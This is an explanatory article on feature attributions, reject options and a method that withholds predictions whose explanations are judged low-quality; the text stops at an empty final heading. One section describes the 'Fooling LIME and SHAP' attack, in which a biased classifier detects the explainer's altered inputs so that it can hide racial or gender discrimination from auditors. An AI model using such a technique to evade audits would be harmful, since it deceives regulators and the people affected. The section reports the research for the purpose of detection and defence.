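# Learning to reject low-quality feature attributions from human feedback

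## Feature attributions and models that can abstain

A feature attribution explains a single prediction by a machine-learning model. It gives each input feature, such as an applicant's income or a patient's age, a number that shows how much the feature raised or lowered the prediction. This helps people check what the model relies on. A reject option lets a model abstain on inputs where a mistake is likely, so that a person can handle the case. The two ideas developed in separate literatures. In 2025, researchers combined them by training systems to abstain when the explanation is likely to be poor, even if the prediction is fine.

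### One shot, five scores

Football clubs and broadcasters use "expected goals" models, which estimate the chance that a shot ends in a goal. A small one might have five input features: the distance from the ball to the goal, the angle between the posts seen from the ball, the goalkeeper's distance from the goal line, the goalkeeper's distance from the midline (the line through the middle of both goals), and the distance to the nearest defender. This model is the predictor, f. For one shot, it outputs a 30% chance of a goal, against an average of 10% over all shots.

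The explainer, written e, is a separate procedure. It takes the predictor and the shot and returns the feature attribution, written z, which consists of five relevance scores. With made-up numbers, z might look like this:

| Feature | This shot | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal | 9 m | +0.12 |
| Angle between the posts | 40° | +0.07 |
| Goalkeeper to goal line | 4 m | −0.02 |
| Goalkeeper to midline | 2 m | +0.06 |
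| Nearest defender | 1 m | −0.03 |

The scores add up to 0.20, the difference between this prediction and the average one. Someone who watches a lot of football may think −0.03 is far too small an effect for a defender a metre away.

That viewer may have found a fault in the explainer or in the predictor. The scores describe the predictor, not football, so an accurate attribution will show a silly rule if the predictor has learned one. The scores also don't show what would happen if the shooter took two more steps forward. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that most attributions measure associations relative to some reference data. They become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

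### Shapley values

The best-known method for computing relevance scores comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to split a team's winnings fairly when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) builds on his solution in a framework called SHAP, which treats the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

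Suppose a model has two features, distance and angle, and its output is 0.10 with neither known, 0.20 with distance alone, 0.12 with the angle alone and 0.30 with both. Distance adds 0.10 if it comes first (from 0.10 to 0.20) and 0.18 if it comes after the angle (from 0.12 to 0.30). Its Shapley value is the average over the two orders, 0.14. The angle's Shapley value is (0.02 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.06, and the two values add up to the full 0.20 increase in output.

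For d features, let F be the set of all of them and let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are known. The score of feature i is

$$z_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is what feature i adds to the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With five features, it equals 1/5 for the empty set, 1/20 for each of the four single features, 1/30 for each of the six pairs, 1/20 for each of the four triples, and 1/5 for the set of all four other features. Each set size therefore has a total weight of 1/5.

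Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only explanation that adds up one score per feature and meets three conditions. The scores must account for the whole prediction. A missing feature must get a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other features, its score must not fall.

v(S) is hard to compute because a predictor built for five numbers cannot run on two. The usual fix is to fill the gaps with values from other shots, known as background data, and average the outputs. This can produce impossible shots, such as one from 30 metres with a 60-degree view of the goal. The alternative is to average only over shots that match this one on the known features, which is much harder to estimate. Sarpong and Commey note that the two choices agree only when the features are independent, and distance and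 angle are not. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions of this sort. They cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Why a second run can give different scores

Even after someone has settled those choices, computing the formula exactly requires an output for every subset of the features. For d features, that means 2^d runs of the model, as Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon note in *Selective Explanations* (2024). Five features have 32 subsets and thirty-nine have about 550 billion, so in practice explainers estimate the result.

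KernelSHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, turns the problem into a regression. It writes each subset as a row of ones and zeros (distance known, angle unknown, and so on), computes the output for that subset, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from the row. If the rows have the right weights, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The right weight for a subset of size s is

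$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

With five features, the weight is 1/5 for each subset of size one or four and 1/15 for each subset of size two or three, so nearly empty and nearly full subsets count most. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, which amounts to requiring that the scores add up.

With many features, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a random sample of subsets, so its coefficients vary from run to run. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, explained one prediction from a census income dataset 250 times and found that nearly all of the error was variance (scatter between runs) rather than bias (a consistent error in one direction). *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Covert and Lee also found that pairing every sampled subset with its complement,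 the subset that contains exactly the other features, reduces the error more efficiently than adding samples alone.

*Shapley Values* also shows that if the features' contributions add, so that no feature's contribution depends on which others are present, the estimate is exact once the sample holds enough different subsets. The scatter therefore comes from interactions between features, and a predictor with strong interactions will have noisier attributions at the same budget.

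According to *RelShap* (2026), which goes through the sampling code, KernelSHAP draws subsets at random only when there are too many to list. The football model has five features and therefore 30 subsets, excluding the empty and full sets. A budget of 100 samples covers them all, so a second run gives the same five scores unless the background data are redrawn at random. With many features, KernelSHAP is still a good estimator by current standards. *PolySHAP* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark by Witter and colleagues that ranks it among the four most accurate.

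LIME is a year older than SHAP. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the observation that a predictor may be far too complicated to summarise as a whole, while a straight line may describe it well enough close to one input. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Switch off random subsets of the features to make many altered copies of the input.
2. Run the predictor on every copy and record the output.
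3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance D from the original, exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how wide "close" is.
4. Pick a small number of features and fit a linear model to the weighted copies.

The coefficients of that linear model are the relevance scores. Lundberg and Lee pointed out that this regression has the same form as KernelSHAP's but uses different weights. LIME's weights are chosen by judgement, so its scores need not match the Shapley values or add up to the prediction.

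The copies are random, so a second run of LIME fits a slightly different line. Ribeiro and colleagues call their method fairly robust to this noise because of the weighting. The weighting can only be part of the answer, because it reduces the influence of distant copies but the nearby ones are also drawn at random.

### When to abstain: Chow's rule

An ordinary predictor returns a prediction for every input, however unusual. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys methods that let a model abstain instead. It traces the field to 1970, when C. K. Chow published the rule that is still central to it.

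The derivation is short. Charge nothing for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer and c for abstaining. If an input belongs to class k with probability P(k), then answering k costs 1 − P(k) on average, because that is how often k is wrong. The cheapest answer is the most probable class. Write p for its probability. The model should abstain when even this answer costs more than abstaining does:

$$1-p>c,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p<1-c$$

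Suppose a wrong prediction about a shot carries a loss of 1 and asking a human analyst carries a loss of 0.2. The threshold is then 0.8. For the shot in the table, the more likely outcome is "no goal", with probability 0.70. Answering has an expected loss of 0.30 and abstaining has a loss of 0.20, so the model abstains. For a shot from 35 metres with a 3% chance of scoring, answering "no goal" has an expected loss of only 0.03, so the model answers. Over 100 shots, 70 of this long-range kind and 30 like the one in the table, the expected loss is 2.1 + 9.0 = 11.1 if the model always answers and 2.1 + 6.0 = 8.1 if it follows the rule. If the loss for abstaining, c, rises to 0.5, the model never abstains, because the more likely of two outcomes always has a probability of at least 0.5.

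The rule also applies when predictions aren't simply right or wrong. In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplham (2025) give its general form, which is to abstain when the expected loss of the best available prediction exceeds the penalty for abstaining. For a numerical target and squared error, that expected loss is the variance of the target.

A serious problem is that the derivation uses the true probabilities, while a trained model supplies only estimates. If the model outputs 0.85 on shots where the truth is 0.70, the rule makes it answer at an average cost of 0.30, when abstaining would have cost 0.20. Hendrickx and colleagues call Chow's rule inappropriate for estimated scores. They prefer a method by Tortorella, which sets the threshold from the costs and the model's measured true and false positive rates.

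### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to abstain. *Ambiguity rejection* is for inputs where the predictor cannot recover the right answer from the features. For example, two shots can have the same five feature values, but one goes in and the other hits the post. More training data will not help, because the difference between the shots, such as how hard the player struck the ball, is not among the features. Ambiguity rejection also applies when the type of model is too simple for the task, as when a straight line has to separate classes with a curved border.

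*Novelty rejection* means abstaining on inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a midfielder's shot from inside his own half while the goalkeeper is stranded upfield. The predictor will still output a prediction for this shot, possibly a confident one, but it will be an extrapolation.

A logistic regression or a decision tree estimates how likely each outcome is given the features, but not how common those features are. Its confidence can therefore flag ambiguous shots but is unreliable for novel ones. Novelty rejection needs a measure of how densely the training data fill the region around an input, such as the distance to the k-th nearest training example.

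Newer work tends to distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that more data would remove. Franc and Paplham say the classical rule accounts only for aleatoric uncertainty, as if the training data were unlimited. A Bayesian version keeps many candidate models, weights them by how well they fit the data, and abstains when the total uncertainty is too high. Franc and Paplham's own rule, from November 2025, abstains based on epistemic uncertainty alone.

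Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the data leave two equally credible candidate models. On one input, both give class A a probability of 0.55. On another, the first gives class A 0.95 and the second gives it 0.15. The average is 0.55 on both inputs, so at c = 0.2 Chow's rule, applied to the average, abstains on both. Franc and Paplham's rule instead uses expected regret, where regret is the extra loss compared with the best predictor possible under the true distribution. For right-or-wrong answers, expected regret is the average of the candidates' own top probabilities minus the top probability of their average. This is 0.55 − 0.55 = 0 on the input where the candidates agree and (0.95 + 0.85) / 2 − 0.55 = 0.35 on the input where they conflict. With c still at 0.2, their rule abstains only where the candidates conflict. It answers where they agree because no predictor could do better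 there.

The evidence for this rule is limited so far. Franc and Paplham tested it on simulated data from cubic curves with added noise, averaging the results over 3,000 trials. It had the lowest regret of the three rules at every training set size, but regret is what it minimises, and the Bayesian rule did almost equally well with little data. Large neural networks would need heavy approximations, which Franc and Paplham leave to future work. Some users may also not want this behaviour. For example, a doctor may not find a diagnosis useful if it is no better than a coin flip, even when no model could improve on it.

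### Kinds of rejector

The rejector decides whether the system answers or abstains. The simplest rejector scores the predictor's confidence on each input and abstains when the score falls below a threshold. The scores do not have to be accurate probabilities. Ranking the inputs well is often enough, because an operator can then set the threshold so that, say, the lowest-scoring 10% go to a person. Using a single threshold means assuming that a given score reflects the same reliability for every input. If the predictor is overconfident about only one class, a separate threshold for that class can help, but setting it takes more data.

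A team can also train a second model as the rejector. When fully separate from the predictor, this model is a filter that takes only the input. It works with any existing predictor and saves computation because the predictor doesn't run on rejected inputs. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that such filters often reject poorly because, without the predictor's output, they can't always make use of its mistakes. Researchers use them mostly to reject novel inputs. The second model can also take the predictor's output. In one design the survey describes, a neural network's outputs feed a nearest-neighbour classifier, which identifies the regions where the network performs poorly.

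Joint training fits the predictor and the rejector together, using one loss that penalizes both errors and abstentions. This lets the predictor ignore examples it will never have to answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv built a neural network with a shared body, one output layer for prediction and another for rejection. However, the loss jumps between fixed values, so the training algorithm needs a smoother substitute. If the penalty for abstaining changes, the team may also have to retrain the whole model.

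All of these methods usually treat that price as a constant, as if the person at the other end were equally reliable on every case. Hendrickx and colleagues concede that in reality it may vary. *Learning to defer*, which Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, makes the person's own errors part of the calculation. Let h be the probability that the person gets this particular input wrong, and t the price of the person's time. The system should hand over the case when

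$$1-p>h+t$$

If t is 0.05, a model with p = 0.70 should decide a shot itself when the analyst gets 40% of such shots wrong, because 0.30 is less than 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45. A model with p = 0.85 should hand the shot over when the analyst gets only 2% of such shots wrong, because 0.15 is more than 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. The fixed threshold of 0.8 leads to the wrong choice in both cases. However, estimating h requires a record of human decisions on cases with known outcomes, which many organisations don't have.

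All these rejectors score the prediction. A correct prediction can still come with relevance scores that an expert finds absurd, and a rejector that uses a confidence threshold will accept it. In May 2024, Monteiro Paes and colleagues applied part of this approach to explanations. Their system estimates which fast, approximate attributions are likely to be inaccurate and improves those with extra computation, so the user always receives a prediction and an explanation.

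*Learning to Reject Low-Quality Explanations via User Feedback* (July 2025) proposes that a model should withhold a prediction that it cannot explain well. Luca Stradiotti and Jesse Davis of KU Leuven and Stefano Teso and Dario Pesenti of the University of Trento wrote the paper and revised the method in March 2026.

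## What makes an explanation low-quality

A system can withhold badly explained predictions only if someone has first defined a bad explanation. In July 2025, Stradiotti and colleagues counted an explanation as low-quality if the user would find it unsatisfactory. In March 2026, they added two tests that a computer can run without human input. Researchers call such tests machine-side metrics because they require only the predictor and the explainer. The common ones measure stability, faithfulness and complexity, whereas users mostly judge plausibility.

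### Stability

Stability is how similar the explanations of one prediction are when someone runs the explainer again:

$$\mathrm{stab}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{z'}\bigl[\mathrm{Sim}(z,z')\bigr]$$

Here z′ is another explanation the explainer could have produced for the same prediction, and Sim measures how similar two explanations are. Stradiotti and colleagues use the Pearson correlation and average it over ten independently generated explanations. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores have a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

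The nine-metre shot in the football example had scores of +0.12 for distance, +0.07 for the angle, −0.02 and +0.06 for the goalkeeper's two distances, and −0.03 for the nearest defender. Suppose a second run, with new background data, gives +0.05, +0.10, +0.03, +0.04 and −0.02 for the same features. The most important feature changes from distance to angle, and one of the goalkeeper scores changes sign, even though the correlation between the two runs is fairly high, at 0.68.

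High stability doesn't prove much either. With only five features and fixed background data, KernelSHAP's scores never change between runs, so stability is exactly 1 for every shot, whether the explanation is good or bad. Low stability is more informative, because it means the scores depend partly on random sampling.

Other researchers instead use "stability" or "robustness" to mean how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 32 datasets by nudging each input 20 times. On cases that all their models classified correctly, the average change was between 0.12 and 0.45 for LIME and between 0.99 and 1.40 for KernelSHAP, depending on how accurate the models were. LIME was much steadier but less faithful, averaging between −0.08 and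 0.28 on the same cases on a faithfulness scale from −1 to 1, against 0.28 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP. Some of the change in KernelSHAP's explanations was probably sampling noise, since it had only 200 samples per explanation and the datasets had 93 features on average.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the predictor used. Nobody can observe this directly in a complicated model, so the metrics estimate it by altering some features and measuring how much the prediction changes.

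Stradiotti and colleagues first split the features into relevant ones, whose scores are not zero, and irrelevant ones, whose scores are exactly zero. Let Δ be the absolute change in the prediction when the input x becomes an altered input x′. They then define

$$\mathrm{suf}=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_I}[\Delta(x,x')],\qquad \mathrm{nec}=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_R}[\Delta(x,x')]$$

where p_I alters only the irrelevant features and p_R only the relevant ones. If the explanation is faithful, altering the irrelevant features should change almost nothing, and altering the relevant ones should change a lot. Two conversions put both quantities on a scale where higher is better, and the harmonic mean combines them:

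$$S=e^{-\mathrm{suf}},\qquad N=1-e^{-\mathrm{nec}},\qquad \mathrm{faith}=\frac{2SN}{S+N}$$

S is the sufficiency score and N the necessity score. Their harmonic mean is low if either score is low, so a high value for one can't make up for a low value for the other.

Suppose an explainer gives a score of zero to the nearest defender and to the goalkeeper's distance from the goal line. Altering those two features moves the 30% prediction by 2 percentage points on average, and altering the other three moves it by 15. Then S = 0.98, N = 0.14 and the faithfulness is 0.24. This is very low for an explanation that picked out the right features, partly because of the scale. A probability can't change by more than 1, so N can't exceed 0.63 and the faithfulness of a classifier's explanation can't exceed 0.77.

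A value like 0.24 therefore means little on its own, so researchers usually compare it with the value for a random explanation. In *Evaluate with the Inverse*, Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025) instead compared an explanation with its own opposite, and found this more reliable across several datasets and types of model.

A bigger problem is that the formula, as written, depends on which scores are zero but not on the size or sign of the others. None of the five scores for the nine-metre shot is zero, so there are no irrelevant features to alter, S is 1, and N comes from altering all five features. Any other attribution without zeros would get the same faithfulness for that shot, even one with every sign reversed. The metric can only distinguish between explanations of the same prediction if some contain zeros. LIME produces zeros by picking a small number of features, whereas plain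 KernelSHAP rarely gives an exact zero to a feature that the predictor uses.

Other faithfulness metrics do check the sizes of the scores. *Infidelity*, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses the relevance scores to predict how much the output will change when the features change, then averages the squared errors. If the defender's score is −0.03 and should be −0.10, infidelity goes up.

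### Complexity

Complexity is the mental effort that an explanation demands of its reader. The usual measure is the entropy of the scores, which is low when a few features carry most of the weight:

$$\mathrm{compl}(z)=-\sum_{i=1}^{d}\bar z_i\ln\bar z_i,\qquad \bar z_i=\frac{|z_i|}{\sum_j|z_j|}$$

For the nine-metre shot, the absolute scores add up to 0.30, so the calculation is as follows:

| Feature | Absolute score | Share | −share × ln(share) |
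|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal | 0.12 | 0.400 | 0.367 |
| Angle between the posts | 0.07 | 0.233 | 0.340 |
| Goalkeeper to goal line | 0.02 | 0.067 | 0.181 |
| Goalkeeper to midline | 0.06 | 0.200 | 0.322 |
| Nearest defender | 0.03 | 0.100 | 0.230 |
| Total | 0.30 | 1.000 | 1.44 |

Complexity for five features reaches its maximum of ln 5 ≈ 1.61 when all five have equal shares. A complexity of 1.44 is equivalent to about 4.2 equally important features (e^1.44 ≈ 4.2), so this explanation is fairly spread out.

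Complexity does not measure accuracy. An attribution that puts all its weight on one randomly chosen feature has a complexity of zero, the best possible value. The maximum complexity also rises with the number of features, which makes comparisons between datasets misleading. Pereira and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between complexity and the number of features.

### Plausibility

Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what a knowledgeable person expects. Stradiotti and colleagues describe it as the match between the attribution z and a ground-truth explanation z\*, assuming that exactly one exists. That assumption fails in football, where nobody knows exactly how many percentage points a defender a metre away should contribute. In practice, researchers ask people to judge plausibility. For example, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations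 with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, asked annotators whether an explanation was consistent with how they would explain the predicted class themselves.

A good explanation of a good model is both plausible and faithful, so the two properties are easy to confuse. The difference is clearer when the model is bad. For example, a model might estimate a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. In its training data, hospital staff used a portable X-ray machine for patients who were too ill to leave their beds, so the type of machine predicts death quite well. A model that relies on the machine type has learned a shortcut, a pattern that holds in the training data for reasons unrelated to the patient's biology. A better model would rely on blood oxygen. Each attribution below gives its largest score to a single feature.

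| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The model relies on blood oxygen, and the attribution puts blood oxygen first. | The model relies on the type of X-ray machine, and the attribution puts the machine first. |
| **Unfaithful** | The model relies on the type of X-ray machine, but the attribution puts blood oxygen first. | The model relies on blood oxygen, but the attribution puts the type of X-ray machine first. |

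A doctor looking at the attribution sees the same thing in both cells of a column. The doctor can use medical knowledge to tell the left column from the right, but telling the top row from the bottom requires experiments on the model.

The faithful but implausible attribution in the top right reveals a real fault in the model. How to handle it depends on who is reading. The doctor is better off without the prediction, since the patient's risk has nothing to do with the machine. The data scientist who maintains the model needs to see the attribution, because the model will fail at any hospital that uses portable machines for everyone. Abstaining protects the patient but hides the fault unless someone reviews the rejected cases.

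The plausible but unfaithful attribution in the bottom left is more dangerous because it gives the doctor no reason to object and the data scientist no reason to examine it.

### Attributions built to mislead

Someone can produce that dangerous case on purpose. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagined a company that wants to deploy a discriminatory classifier and show regulators harmless explanations of it. They exploited the fact that the altered inputs LIME and KernelSHAP rely on often look nothing like real people. The attack takes three steps:

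1. Alter real records in the same way as the explainer would.
2. Train a second classifier to tell the altered records from the real ones.
3. Make the biased decision when a record looks real, and a decision based on some harmless feature when it looks altered.

Slack and colleagues tried this on 6,172 criminal defendants from Florida in the COMPAS dataset, with a classifier that decided who was high-risk purely by race. They also tried it on crime data from 1,994 US communities, again using race, and on 1,000 German loan applicants, using gender. They report that standard LIME and SHAP attributions did not show race or gender as important for any test case.

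These attributions accurately describe how the classifier treats altered records, but not how it treats real people. An expert would find nothing to object to. The attributions would probably pass a stability test too, because each rerun uses more altered records, on which the classifier behaves just as harmlessly. Even a faithfulness metric can miss the problem if it alters the features as crudely as the explainer does. To detect the deception, its altered records have to look real enough to trigger the biased decisions.

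A 2020 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani examined how misleading explanations can manipulate people's trust in a model. Researchers are still working on defences against the technical attack. *SHLIME* (2025), for instance, uses the COMPAS attack as its reference point.

Different explainers can give different scores for the same prediction, which researchers call the *disagreement problem*. Someone who wants a particular explanation can therefore try several ordinary explainers and keep the one that gives it, without building a special classifier. As *XAI-Units* (2025) points out, there is usually no ground truth to show which explainer is right, so most metrics give only a rough idea of how one method compares with another.

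### Do the metrics agree with one another?

Faithfulness metrics don't all measure the same thing, so it matters which one a team chooses. Sarpong and Commey describe an early test by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked highest on one metric often ranked lowest on another. M4, a 2023 benchmark, also found weak correlations and contradictory rankings among metrics.

Newer results are somewhat more mixed. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that process documents, found moderate correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 between one faithfulness metric and several others. Two more metrics did not correlate with the rest. In the tests by Pereira and colleagues, one faithfulness metric clearly separated the explainers and another barely did. Feature ablation clearly scored best on the first metric, but this result is close to circular because both the method and the metric work by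 removing features and recording the change in output.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the best account of why the metrics disagree. It proves that three well-known metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One is infidelity. The other two, from DeYoung and colleagues, apply to explanations that name a few important features. *Sufficiency* is the drop in output when only the named features remain, which should be small, and *comprehensiveness* is the drop when they are removed, which should be large.

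A made-up case shows how the last two can conflict. The full model gives a shot a 30% chance of scoring. In one explanation, the important feature is the distance to goal, and in the other it is the goalkeeper's distance from the midline.

| Named feature | Output with this feature alone | Output without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
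| Distance to goal | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Goalkeeper to midline | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Distance scores highest on sufficiency and the goalkeeper's position scores highest on comprehensiveness, and both results are correct. Distance alone nearly reproduces the prediction, but the model can also do without it because the angle carries much of the same information, whereas no other feature can replace the goalkeeper's position.

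Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "be faithful" is an incomplete instruction. An explanation is accurate or inaccurate only once someone has settled what it means. A list of scores could mean that these features are enough for the prediction, that the prediction depends on them, or that each score forecasts a change in output. The harmonic mean in Stradiotti and colleagues' formula effectively requires the first two together. This is reasonable, but strict when features overlap, as they do in most real tabular data. In the example, it would penalise the explanation that names distance.

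### Do the metrics agree with people?

Stradiotti and colleagues based their July 2025 definition on the claim that machine-side metrics do not match human judgement. In one of the studies they cite, Colin and colleagues (2022) had people learn from an image classifier's explanations and then guess its output on new images. The faithfulness of the explanations had no clear link to the accuracy of the guesses, and on some datasets more faithful explanations went with worse guesses.

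That study compared explainers whose explanations also differed in appearance. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by simulating the classifier, so they knew the true explanation and could degrade it by a chosen amount. They showed 200 people line graphs with a highlighted region that supposedly drove the classifier's decision. The highlight overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the classifier's decision on 20 more graphs, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

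| Correctness of the explanation | Average accuracy of participants | Share who said they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 59% |
| 70% | 54% | 40% |
| 55% | 53% | 37% |

At 85% correctness, average accuracy was 63%, and the study could not establish whether the drop from 69% was real. Below 85%, most people were close to guessing, and lowering correctness from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. This gives some support to treating faithfulness as a threshold that explanations must meet, but it doesn't show where to set the threshold for a different metric.

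The last column is worrying for a definition that relies on users, because well over a third of participants shown badly wrong explanations still said they understood the system. What participants said about the explanations was related to their own accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. However, Baer and colleagues chose a task in which nobody had relevant knowledge. A football analyst or a doctor working in their own field might notice an error, at least when it made the explanation implausible.

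User satisfaction seems an even weaker signal. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) argues that most explanations make users more satisfied, regardless of quality or correctness, and that comparing an explanation with no explanation therefore proves very little.

Another test of the match is whether metrics can predict people's ratings. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 167 people on 85 counterfactual explanations, which show a change to the input that would have flipped the prediction. Across all 85, only one of seven metrics correlated significantly with overall perceived quality, at 0.31. People preferred fewer and smaller changes in explanations about poisonous mushrooms but richer explanations about obesity, which is a reason to doubt that a fixed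 penalty for complexity would suit everyone. Combining the metrics did little to improve predictions of the ratings, though with 25 to 30 explanations per dataset the study could only detect large effects. Counterfactuals are also a different kind of explanation from attributions, so these results are only weak evidence about attributions.

Language models are better at predicting how people will judge explanations. *XAI-Arena* (2026) had them rate explanations for clarity, usefulness for the task and several other qualities, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings. But this agreement doesn't show that language models can tell whether an explanation is right about the predictor. A model that imitates human readers well could give high ratings to the same reassuring but wrong explanations that mislead people.

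### From the user's view to three conditions

The July 2025 definition uses only the human judgement. The main argument for it is that the user has to act on the explanation. If a doctor can't believe an attribution, it doesn't help her decide anything, however faithful it is. The definition also removes the need to choose between faithfulness metrics that contradict each other.

But it accepts everything in the left column of the pneumonia table, including the attribution that credits blood oxygen when the model used the type of X-ray machine. It also accepts a plausible attribution that would have looked quite different on a second run. The consequences could be serious in lending. US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and official guidance requires these to describe the factors the lender actually considered. If a credit model relied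 on something improper, a rejector that perfectly matched users' opinions would hold back the attribution that revealed this and release one that blamed a low income.

The March 2026 definition closes this gap in principle. An explanation is high-quality only if it is faithful, stable and plausible:

$$y=y_{\mathrm{faith}}\times y_{\mathrm{stab}}\times y_{\mathrm{plaus}}$$

Each term is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so a single fail makes the explanation low-quality. The plausibility label comes from human judgement, and the other two come from automated metrics.

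The weak correlation between metrics and human ratings can support either definition. In July, Stradiotti and colleagues took it as a reason to look beyond the metrics. But if human ratings reveal little about faithfulness, that is also a reason to measure faithfulness separately. The second argument seems stronger, at least where a false explanation could do real harm.

The stricter definition can leave a person with many more cases to handle. If 10% of explanations failed each condition, independently of the others, 27% would fail at least one (1 − 0.9³). Someone also has to choose the pass marks, and neither faithfulness nor stability has a natural one. Stradiotti and colleagues used a percentage threshold for both metrics and repeated their tests with values of 5% and 20%.

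Some bad explanations will still meet these conditions. The faithfulness label is only as reliable as the metric behind it, and the formula above doesn't distinguish a sensible attribution from an absurd one if neither contains a zero. A classifier built to deceive could also pass if the metric's altered records looked artificial. The conditions don't limit complexity, so a complex attribution is acceptable unless the expert marks it down.

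Both definitions label the faithful but implausible attribution low-quality, so the attribution that shows the pneumonia model relying on the X-ray machine is rejected.

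## Withholding a prediction that cannot be explained well

Stradiotti and colleagues propose a system that also withholds the prediction when it rejects an attribution. They call the task of training such a system *learning to reject low-quality explanations*, or LtX. If the system rejected the attribution in the pneumonia example, the doctor would see neither the patient's estimated risk nor the scores that traced it to the X-ray machine.

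### The rule

An LtX system has a predictor f, an explainer e and a rejector, which consists of a scoring function r and a threshold τ. For an input x, it computes the prediction f(x), then the attribution z, then a quality score r(z), which is lower for worse explanations. Its output is

$$m(x)=\begin{cases}\text{abstain} & \text{if } r(z)<\tau\\ (f(x),\,z) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If τ is 0.40 and the attribution for the nine-metre shot scores 0.35, the analyst gets neither the 30% chance of a goal nor the five relevance scores. If the attribution scored exactly 0.40, the analyst would get both. The rule has no option in between, such as returning the prediction alone.

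A higher τ makes the system more cautious and leaves people with more cases to handle. Stradiotti and colleagues suggest two ways to choose τ. An organisation can match the rejection rate to the number of cases its staff have time to handle, so if an analyst can handle 20 of every 200 shots, the rate is 10%. Or it can match the rate to the share of low-quality explanations in the training data.

### Rejecting predictions and rejecting explanations

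Researchers call the older approach, which rejects predictions, *learning to reject* (LtR). It differs from LtX in several ways:

| | LtR | LtX |
|---|---|---|
| What the rejector scores | The input, the prediction or both | The explanation, plus its faithfulness and stability in the March 2026 version |
| What counts as an error | A prediction too far from the truth | An explanation that fails the quality definition |
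| Where the labels come from | Known outcomes in ordinary training data | People who judge explanations, plus two metrics in the March 2026 version |
| What has to run before the system can abstain | Sometimes only the rejector | The predictor and the explainer |
| What improves in the accepted set | Accuracy | The share of good explanations |

"Too far from the truth" depends on the task. Hendrickx and colleagues usually allow no error in classification and a small one in regression.

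Stradiotti and colleagues give three reasons why a team can't simply reuse a prediction rejector. First, it looks for inputs where the predictor is likely to be wrong, but a correct prediction can have an unreliable explanation. Second, replacing its score with an existing metric of explanation quality doesn't help, because those metrics don't measure what the user thinks. Third, training a prediction rejector requires only inputs with known outcomes, whereas training an explanation rejector requires people to judge explanations, which takes time, and few organisations already have such judgements. The second reason is weaker under the March 2026 definition, which includes two of those metrics.

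The next table shows what perfect rejectors would do with 1,000 hypothetical predictions. Of these predictions, 90% are right and 20% have poor explanations, and correctness is independent of explanation quality.

| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right prediction** | 720 cases: neither rejector abstains | 180 cases: only the explanation rejector abstains |
| **Wrong prediction** | 80 cases: only the prediction rejector abstains | 20 cases: both abstain |

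The prediction rejector abstains on 100 cases. The remaining 900 predictions are all correct, but 180 of them (20%) have poor explanations. The explanation rejector abstains on 200 cases, including 180 with correct predictions. The remaining 800 cases all have good explanations, but accuracy stays at 90% (720 of 800).

Accuracy would improve if poor explanations and wrong predictions tended to occur together. If 50 of the 200 poor explanations belonged to wrong predictions, accuracy in the accepted set would rise to 94% (750 of 800). Stradiotti and colleagues expect only a marginal gain, from cases where the predictor errs because its reasoning differs from the expert's.

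Using both rejectors would leave the 720 cases where the prediction is right and well explained, and people would have to handle the other 280. Stradiotti and colleagues recommend this combination but don't test it in either version of their paper.

### The argument for withholding

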